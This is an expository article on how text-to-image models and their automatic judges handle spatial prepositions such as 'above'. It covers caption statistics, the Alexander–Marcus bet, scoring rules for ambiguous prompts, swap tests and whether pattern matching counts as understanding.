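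*Getting Space Right* (2026) describes a program that splits the prompt into spatial claims, checks them with tools that measure the image, and decides which of two pictures fits better. Because it compares pictures, it needs no cut-off between "above" and "not above". However, splitting the prompt means choosing a structure for the sentence. For "a bird above a box on a table", the program must check either that the box is on the table or that the bird is. If it checks the first, it will mark down a picture that is correct under the second reading.

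### Prepositions in training captions

Image models learn what prepositions look like from captioned pictures, but they may not learn much from them. For *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) searched LAION-2B, a training dataset of captioned images from the internet. After removing phrases such as "under $25", they found common spatial prepositions in only about 0.22% of the captions.

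| Preposition | Share of captions | Roughly one caption in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| in front of | 0.0862% | 1,200 |
| behind | 0.0489% | 2,000 |
| above | 0.0422% | 2,400 |
| under | 0.0097% | 10,000 |
| below | 0.0040% | 25,000 |
| to the left of | 0.0005% | 200,000 |

"Above" was about ten times as common as "below", which fits Sim and colleagues' explanation of their results. Spatial uses of "above" are rare, but if the collection has about two billion captions, as its name suggests, more than 800,000 of them contain one.

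Many of those captions would be poor examples. People tend to leave out relations that are obvious from the picture, such as a house being above the water. When they do mention left or right, they may mean the viewer's side or the subject's, and internet captions follow no single convention. Kamath and colleagues quote one caption that includes "Directly above and copy space" without making clear what is above what.

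The weakness also affects scoring, because researchers have often judged image models using similarity scores from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. When Kamath and colleagues had one version of CLIP choose between captions that differed only in the preposition, it averaged 41.8% correct across three tests, where guessing would give 41.7%. People scored an estimated 98.8%, although the researchers had chosen or taken most of the photographs so that the answer would be clear. Gokhale and colleagues also found that swapping "left" for "right" or "above" for "below" in a prompt hardly changed a picture's CLIP score.

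Kamath and colleagues trained CLIP further on four million LAION captions that contained prepositions, but its average score rose only from 41.8% to 42.2%. The model was small by current standards, and the result applies to matching captions with images, not to generating images from them.

Developers have since changed the captions. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on longer, more detailed ones written by a program, so the LAION figures may be a poor guide to what newer image models learn from. In a caption written by a program, "left" can still be the viewer's left or that of the person or object pictured. If the program always used the viewer's left, an image model could learn that convention well and have very few examples of the other, which is the pattern Gu and colleagues found.

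## When a picture shows that a model misread the caption

If an image model draws the fly just beyond the back of a fallen donkey, most people will call the picture wrong, but a few would have drawn it that way. It seems unfair to fail the model for this. If a competent English speaker might have drawn the same picture from the caption, the picture can't show that the model lacks something English speakers have.

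It is hard to know how far to take this argument. If the fly is underneath the donkey, someone could still say that the camera was upside down, or that the donkey is jumping over the viewer's head. A determined defender of the model can always think of such an explanation, and if we accept them all, we can't use pictures to test whether the model misread the caption.

For some prompts, unlimited charity is reasonable. *MAR-MAER* (2026) describes a test with 200 abstract or multi-meaning prompts, such as "freedom" and "the sound of silence". Ten people rated whether the five pictures for each prompt were plausible and differed in a meaningful way. The test had no list of right answers, and it's hard to see how one could be written. "Above" is much more restrictive, so charity towards a picture of the fly needs a limit.

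### Charity in the Alexander–Marcus dispute

Both arguments came up in a 2022 exchange between Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The exchange was at first about text. In 2020, Marcus had published a list of sentences that the language model GPT-2 completed badly, as evidence that such systems don't understand what they write. In his post *My Bet*, Alexander tried nine of them on a newer version of GPT-3 and counted between five and seven successes, depending on how strict one is.

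Alexander defended some of the remaining failures as sensible readings. The model completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Marcus had counted the same answer from GPT-2 as a mistake, since people in Trenton, New Jersey, mostly speak English. But people rarely say in English that they are fluent in English, so Spanish is a reasonable guess. When Alexander asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered English.

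Another prompt described leaving keys in a pub and going home, and ended "My keys are now". The model completed it with "in my purse". Alexander thought "now" suggested that the keys had moved. A first rewording produced "gone", and only a question-and-answer version produced the correct answer, that the keys were on the table in the bar. This example is less convincing than Trenton, because anyone who keeps rewording a prompt until the answer is right will always find a charitable explanation.

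Still, rewording turns an excuse into a prediction. If the model only misjudged what Marcus was asking, a clearer question should fix the answer.

Alexander also gave an example of a human misreading. He wrote "the top prompt" about a prompt in which somebody wants to buy Jack a top. Each time he reread the phrase, he thought it meant the first prompt in the article. These misreadings aren't evidence that he doesn't understand the word "top".

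Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the question was whether the same general kind of failure persisted, not whether the same sentences still caused it. Developers might also have added the published examples to the training data, though Alexander had tried a similar example alongside each prompt to check for this. Marcus's collaborator Ernest Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts that the older model got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed any that the newer model handled worse.

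A test made up of questions that an older model got wrong can show progress where there is none. Suppose the older model and a newer one each have a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. The newer model will get about 60% of the older one's failures right, so accuracy will seem to have risen from 0% to 60%.

Marcus's method has the opposite bias because he and Davis look for prompts that break a model. Such prompts can show that a weakness exists but not how common it is. They had only borrowed access to DALL-E 2 and tested 14 prompts. Marcus acknowledged that this kind of testing gives at best "a pretty good hunch".

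In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander reported that a five-year-old got 73% right on the same kind of questions, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child is a small sample, but her result shows that giving ridiculous answers doesn't necessarily mean lacking some basic ability.

### The bet on five image prompts

Alexander was also the blogger whose bet Surge AI checked. The bet was with a reader called Vitor, who thought that image models would need a real model of the world to combine the parts of a scene correctly. They agreed on five prompts in June 2022, which asked for:

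- a stained-glass picture set in a library, where a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder
- an oil painting, set in a factory, of a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat
- a digital picture of a desert, with a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D picture of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

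Under the bet, the best image model available on 1 June 2025 would draw each prompt ten times. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The table draws on Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), the lenient scores Alexander gave in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, and a score from the LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*.

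| Date | Image model | Judge | Prompts passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| Later in 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | Surge AI's raters | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI's raters | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | LessWrong post | 4 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander | 5 |

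The official judge, the writer Gwern, agreed that Alexander had won. The verdict required some leniency about the basketball, which Gwern was willing to call red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

In January 2024, Surge AI noted that the cat prompt was ambiguous and scored the pictures by the reading its raters thought most likely, in which the hat is on the cat. Nine of the ten pictures passed. If the man was wearing the hat in the tenth, that picture correctly showed the less popular reading.

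The terms were easier than they look. Suppose each picture has only a 10% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten is right is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

and the chance of this happening for at least three of the five prompts is about 77%. So a model that was wrong nine times out of ten would probably have won the bet. The 2025 result was much stronger than the terms required, since the model got all five prompts right on the first try. With a 10% success rate, that would happen once in 100,000 attempts.

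Marcus conceded the bet in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* but denied that the result showed mastery of compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. The prompts had been public for three years and could have entered the training data. Within minutes he found new failures. ChatGPT 4o failed four times in a row on a prompt for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. Alexander's own harder prompt, which combined the fox, the raven and the basketball with a newspaper headline, also failed.

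Alexander is right that a particular failure is poor evidence of a permanent limit, since newer models did tasks that critics had said required real understanding. Marcus is also right that success on famous prompts is poor evidence of a general ability, and this still applies to newer successes. For example, Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who is riding a pelican on a bicycle. That reversal is now a well-known test too, because Marcus wrote an essay called "Horse Rides Astronaut" in 2022.

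### No reading, a minority reading or the majority reading

The best way to avoid excusing every picture is to decide which readings of the caption to allow before looking at the model's pictures. A researcher could have people draw the caption, show the drawings to other people, and allow any reading that more than, say, 5% of them accept. A picture with the fly beyond the donkey's back might then count as correct, but one that fits the caption only if the camera was upside down wouldn't.

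A picture that fits none of the allowed readings is a failure, but the cause isn't always a misread preposition. *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) lists three main ways image models fail on spatial prompts: they put an object in the wrong place, leave one out, or fuse two together. For example, none of the methods it compared with its own drew the vase in "a vase above a fire hydrant", so those pictures tell us little about whether the models can interpret "above".

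Even when an object is in the wrong place, the model might have read the caption correctly but drawn the scene wrongly. Some image models have one part that processes the text and another that makes the picture. In *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the text-processing part of some models could distinguish sentences that differed in word order, although the pictures didn't reflect the difference.

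If a picture fits a minority reading of the caption, the model has produced something most people wouldn't have chosen. That can matter to the user, but it's evidence of a misreading only if the prompt or the situation had ruled that reading out.

A picture that fits the majority reading is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Flies are usually higher than donkeys, so a model given the caption "a fly above a donkey" would often put the fly in the right place even if it ignored "above".

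### Three scoring rules

Suppose 100 people draw a fly above a donkey that is lying on its side. Eighty go by gravity and put it over the flank, and 20 go by the donkey's own axes and put it beyond the back. These numbers are invented, and Carlson's ratings suggest that the real minority is smaller. Three image models each draw the same scene ten times:

| | Over the flank | Beyond the back | Below on either reading |
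| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Model A | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

In Model C's picture, the fly is lower than the donkey's body and past its hooves, so the fly is below the donkey whether "below" is defined by gravity or by the donkey's own orientation.

One rule counts only the majority reading as correct, and another counts any permitted reading. A third compares the whole spread of pictures with the spread of human drawings, using the total variation distance:

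distance = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of people who chose reading *i* and *q*ᵢ is the share of the model's pictures that fit it. The distance is 0 when the shares match exactly and 1 when they don't overlap at all. For model A it is

½ (|0.8 − 1| + |0.2 − 0| + |0 − 0|) = 0.2

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority reading | 100% | 80% | 0% |
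| Any permitted reading | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Distance from people (lower is better) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

Model A is best under the majority rule, model B is best under the distance rule, and they tie under the permissive rule. Model C does poorly under all three, because differences in how people interpret the caption can't explain its errors.

The majority rule suits a product that gives each user one picture. If the user is a random member of the group, model A will give them the reading they want 80% of the time. Model B will manage only

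0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

so copying human variety makes it less useful for this purpose. The permissive rule is the right one for asking whether a model misread the caption.

The distance is useful for checking whether a model's pictures represent the range of ways people understand a caption, but it is a bad measure of competence. Someone who always goes by gravity would also get 0.2, and someone who always goes by the donkey's axes would get 0.8, although both understand the caption. People differ in how they read it, but that doesn't mean each person chooses at random between readings.

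The distance also doesn't always separate models that make mistakes from those that don't. Suppose a fourth model draws eight flies over the flank and two below the donkey. Its distance is 0.2, the same as for model A, which made no mistakes.

Ten pictures are too few to measure the distance well. A model that followed the human split exactly would still draw all ten flies over the flank 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so model A might be such a model. By chance alone, such a model's average distance in sets of ten would be about 0.1. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a related score, soft accuracy, which measures the overlap between predictions and human judgments. It would have the same problem with small samples.

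### Disagreement that lasts

Accepting a minority reading makes sense only if those 20 people actually understood the caption that way. If they just weren't concentrating, a model that matched them would be copying their mistakes.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreements about language are mostly noise of this kind. They showed each of 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. In one pair, the first sentence described three dogs on a sidewalk and the second stated that there was more than one dog. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

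The researchers reasoned that noise would scatter the ratings around a single value in a bell curve. For each pair, they used some of the ratings to fit a single bell curve and, separately, a mixture that could have several peaks. Then they checked which predicted ten other ratings better. For most pairs there was no difference, but when there was, the mixture nearly always did better, so the separate peaks also appeared in ratings the researchers hadn't used to find them. Disagreement also persisted when they varied the amount of context.

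The same method would work for the fly. If people placed it in two clusters, one over the flank and one beyond the back, and new people produced the same two clusters, there would be two readings. A single wide cluster would suggest vagueness, and one fly under the donkey would probably be a mistake.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that models should have to predict the full range of human judgments. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) similarly argues that when people disagree systematically, the spread of their answers is a better target than any single answer. But *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that this variation contains noise as well as signal, so not every odd answer should be treated as a valid interpretation.

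*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) found no clear overall change in disagreement when people judged photographs instead of captions. The study used 225 photographs and their captions. The same five people judged whether a statement followed from the caption and later whether it followed from the photograph. Disagreement fell for 63 items and rose for 85. The researchers had chosen items whose labels were likely to change when a photograph replaced the caption, so these numbers may not apply to ordinary captions.

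When the five people split three to two, both sides were fairly confident, with an overall average of about 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 when all five agreed. Riedler and colleagues examined 850 pairs of explanations and found 157 in which a person gave the same answer twice but for different reasons. Two judges who both accept a picture of the fly may likewise interpret the caption differently.

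The 13 vision-language models in the study were less accurate with photographs than with captions. Their answers also matched the distribution of human answers less closely with photographs, so researchers will still have to ask people to find out how they disagree about a picture.

### Prompts that human variation can't excuse

Some tests avoid the problem by comparing a model's pictures for related prompts. Anyone who understands "above" will draw something different for "below", even though people may disagree about how far "above" extends. If the donkey is standing up, the four prompts in the table have only two correct arrangements. The last two columns show how a model would do if it ignored the preposition and followed a simple rule.

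| Prompt | Should be higher | Fly always higher | First-named thing always higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fly is above the donkey | fly | Pass | Pass |
| The donkey is above the fly | donkey | Fail | Pass |
| The fly is below the donkey | donkey | Fail | Fail |
| The donkey is below the fly | fly | Pass | Fail |

Swapping the two objects reveals a model that always draws the fly higher, but not one that always puts the first-named object on top. Replacing "above" with "below" reveals both. The first and last prompts describe the same arrangement, so a model should draw that arrangement for both. *MetaLogic* (2025) tests image models with pairs of equivalent prompts like these.

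The donkey needs to be standing because a model could draw the same picture of a fallen donkey for both prompts, and a charitable judge could pass it both times by switching frames of reference. If the fly is beyond the fallen donkey's back and slightly lower than its body, the fly is above the donkey by the donkey's own axes, but the donkey is above the fly by gravity.

With a fallen donkey, the researcher can state the frame instead. One prompt could put the fly "higher from the ground, over its side" and another "just beyond its back". If model A draws both correctly, its ten identical choices reflected a preference. If it puts the fly over the flank both times, it is ignoring part of the second prompt, and ambiguity can't explain the error. Stated frames are still hard for image models, as Gu and colleagues found when the reference object's left and right were reversed.

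Zhu and colleagues built a test called SemVarBench from 11,454 sets of three sentences. The first two sentences use the same words in a different order, which changes the meaning, as in "a cat chasing a mouse" and "a mouse chasing a cat". The third means the same as the first. An image model generates a picture for each sentence, and a vision-language model scores how well each picture fits each sentence, giving equal weight to the objects and the relation between them.

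Call the sentences T₁, T₂ and T₃, the pictures I₁, I₂ and I₃, and the match between a sentence and a picture S(T, I). The test measures how much the match changes when the meaning changes, and subtracts how much it changes when the meaning stays the same:

changed = |S(T₁, I₂) − S(T₁, I₁)| + |S(T₂, I₂) − S(T₂, I₁)|

unchanged = |S(T₁, I₃) − S(T₁, I₁)| + |S(T₃, I₃) − S(T₃, I₁)|

score = changed − unchanged

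Let T₁ be "the fly is above the donkey", T₂ "the donkey is above the fly" and T₃ "the donkey is below the fly". A perfect model loses half a mark whenever a picture meets the wrong sentence, so it scores (0.5 + 0.5) − 0 = 1. A model that always draws the fly on top scores 0. Yet its pictures match their own sentences well, with an average of

(1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.83

Zhu and colleagues tested 13 image models in 2024. The best two, CogView-3-Plus and Ideogram 2, had an average match of about 0.81 but scored only 0.20 on the test. Ideogram 2 scored 0.19 for attributes such as colour and 0.07 for relations. Newer models may do much better. The judging models' scores correlated only moderately with human raters' scores (up to 0.54).

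Because the formula uses absolute differences, a model that reliably drew "above" as "below" and "below" as "above" would also score 1. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well while being consistently wrong, so researchers need both the test score and the ordinary match.

Zhu and colleagues also trained one model on equal numbers of pictures of cats chasing dogs and dogs chasing cats. The model then drew a mouse chasing a cat correctly in 3 of 30 pictures, and a cat chasing a mouse in 3 of 30. For a bull and a man, the two counts were 4 and 5. Balanced training on one pair evidently didn't carry over to chasing between other pairs.

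Automatic judges need to pass swap tests too. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports that CLIP preferred a caption with the wrong spatial relation to the correct caption 66% of the time. In *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026), one vision-language model answered 88.85% of questions about photographs correctly, but it was consistent on only 81.03% when the two objects swapped roles in the question and 78.31% when they swapped places in the picture. If consistency means answering both versions correctly, independent errors would give a score of about 79% (0.8885²), so much of the drop comes from requiring two correct answers. Five other models were perfect on simple computer-generated scenes.

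A quick way to check any judge is to ask it whether the swapped caption is also true of the same picture, as *HalluPrism* (2026) does. A judge that accepts both captions isn't using the preposition.

### One picture is one draw

An image model starts from random noise, which is set by a number called the random seed, so the same prompt gives a different picture with each seed. One correct picture may therefore be due to chance.

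Suppose a model places the fly and donkey at random, one higher than the other. It has a 50% chance of getting "the fly is above the donkey" right, and a 25% chance of getting both that and "the fly is below the donkey" right. For all four prompts in the earlier table, the chance is about 6%, and with two pictures for each prompt it is 0.4%. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025) applies the same rule to prompts that combine counting, position and negation. If the abilities are independent, the chance of getting everything right is the product of the separate chances.

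The rule also penalizes good models. A model that places the fly correctly 90% of the time will get all four prompts right only 66% of the time. Reporting the success rate for each prompt makes more sense than requiring a perfect set.

Generating several pictures from one caption helps less if the pictures are nearly identical. For *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024), Tang, Zhang and colleagues generated up to 300 pictures for each of 50 prompts and measured their similarity with a formula fitted to human judgments. On average, Imagen began to produce near-duplicates after 10 to 50 pictures, and DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL after 50 to 200.

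The wording also affected how similar the pictures were. DALL-E 3's pictures of "orange ball against white background" had a similarity of 0.68 out of 1, which rose to 0.99 when the prompt specified a matte orange ball in the centre and a pure white background. Across many prompts, Tang and colleagues found that pictures varied less when the prompt was longer and more when a word had more senses. "Saw", for example, produced more variety than "tomato".

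This suggests that image models sometimes draw different readings of an ambiguous word. But overall similarity can't show which reading a picture uses, whether a model or a person drew it. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) measures variety in one named aspect at a time. This would suit spatial captions better, and the aspect could be the frame of reference.

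Random seeds also let researchers choose which pictures to show. *Draw and Tell* (2026) describes an image model trained to write descriptions of what it draws. The researchers tested it on 100 ambiguous prompts with three seeds each. The main paper reports the seed with the largest margin of wins, and the appendix gives the other two and the average. A written description could help distinguish a minority reading from a mistake, if it matches the picture.

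### Asking which reading the user meant

Commenters on one of Alexander's Astral Codex Ten posts pointed out that people given short, unclear prompts would ask for more detail, and that a language model could do the same. Mehrabi and colleagues built a system that does this for ambiguous prompts.

Questions take time, so they are worth asking only when a wrong guess is likely and expensive enough. With the 80–20 split, a model that always goes by gravity disappoints 20% of users. Asking first is better if

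cost of asking < 0.2 × cost of a wrong picture

If a picture takes only a few seconds to make, it may be easier to draw both versions and let the user choose. Asking first takes little effort compared with making an illustration for a printed manual. If the donkey is standing, no question is needed, because every frame of reference leads to the same picture.

*T-DIG* (2026) observes that people want different kinds of variety from the same prompt, and trains a model to respond to requests for a particular kind. For example, someone could ask for pictures that change the fly's position but keep the same donkey.

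A model's question is also some evidence that it has detected the ambiguity if the question identifies the two readings, as "Over its side, or out from its back?" does, rather than asking about something else, such as the fly's colour. But a developer could program a model to ask about frames of reference whenever a prompt contains "above", whether or not the donkey has fallen over.

### Matching people without understanding

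The same doubt applies to every test in this section. A program could match the human split perfectly by putting the fly over the flank with probability 0.8 and beyond the back with probability 0.2. It would get the same distance as model B, but nobody would say it understood the caption.

Marcus notes that many different mechanisms can produce the same output, so a single picture is weak evidence of how a model made it. Replying to Alexander's prediction, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the main goal of human language is to express and perceive intentions, which is different from extrapolating text. On this view, a model could place the fly correctly every time without understanding that someone wanted something from it.

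A common version of the objection is that a model might be working from a giant table of remembered answers. Swapped prompts make this less plausible, because the table would have to be enormous. VISOR's 80 objects and four relations already give 25,280 prompts. With three different objects and two relations, there are

80 × 79 × 78 × 4 × 4 ≈ 7.9 million

and most of those scenes have probably never appeared in a photograph. A model that did well on a random sample of them would need some general way of using the words.

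Alexander and Marcus disagree about whether that general way amounts to understanding. Alexander thinks pattern matching and understanding are not fundamentally different, because people match patterns too, and "real understanding" is our name for matching patterns as deep as the ones humans can match. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, take a similar view. They found that language models could translate sentences made largely of nonsense words, turning "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". They conclude that pattern matching is a key ingredient of real intelligence, not an alternative to it.

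Someone who sides with Marcus can accept all of this and still say that a pattern-matching system may lack a model of the world, and that the lack will show up in a prompt nobody has tried yet. Further tests can make this less likely but can't rule it out, even for people. But we have other reasons to think that people understand "above". They learned the word by looking at things and reaching for them, and they can usually explain what they meant by a drawing.
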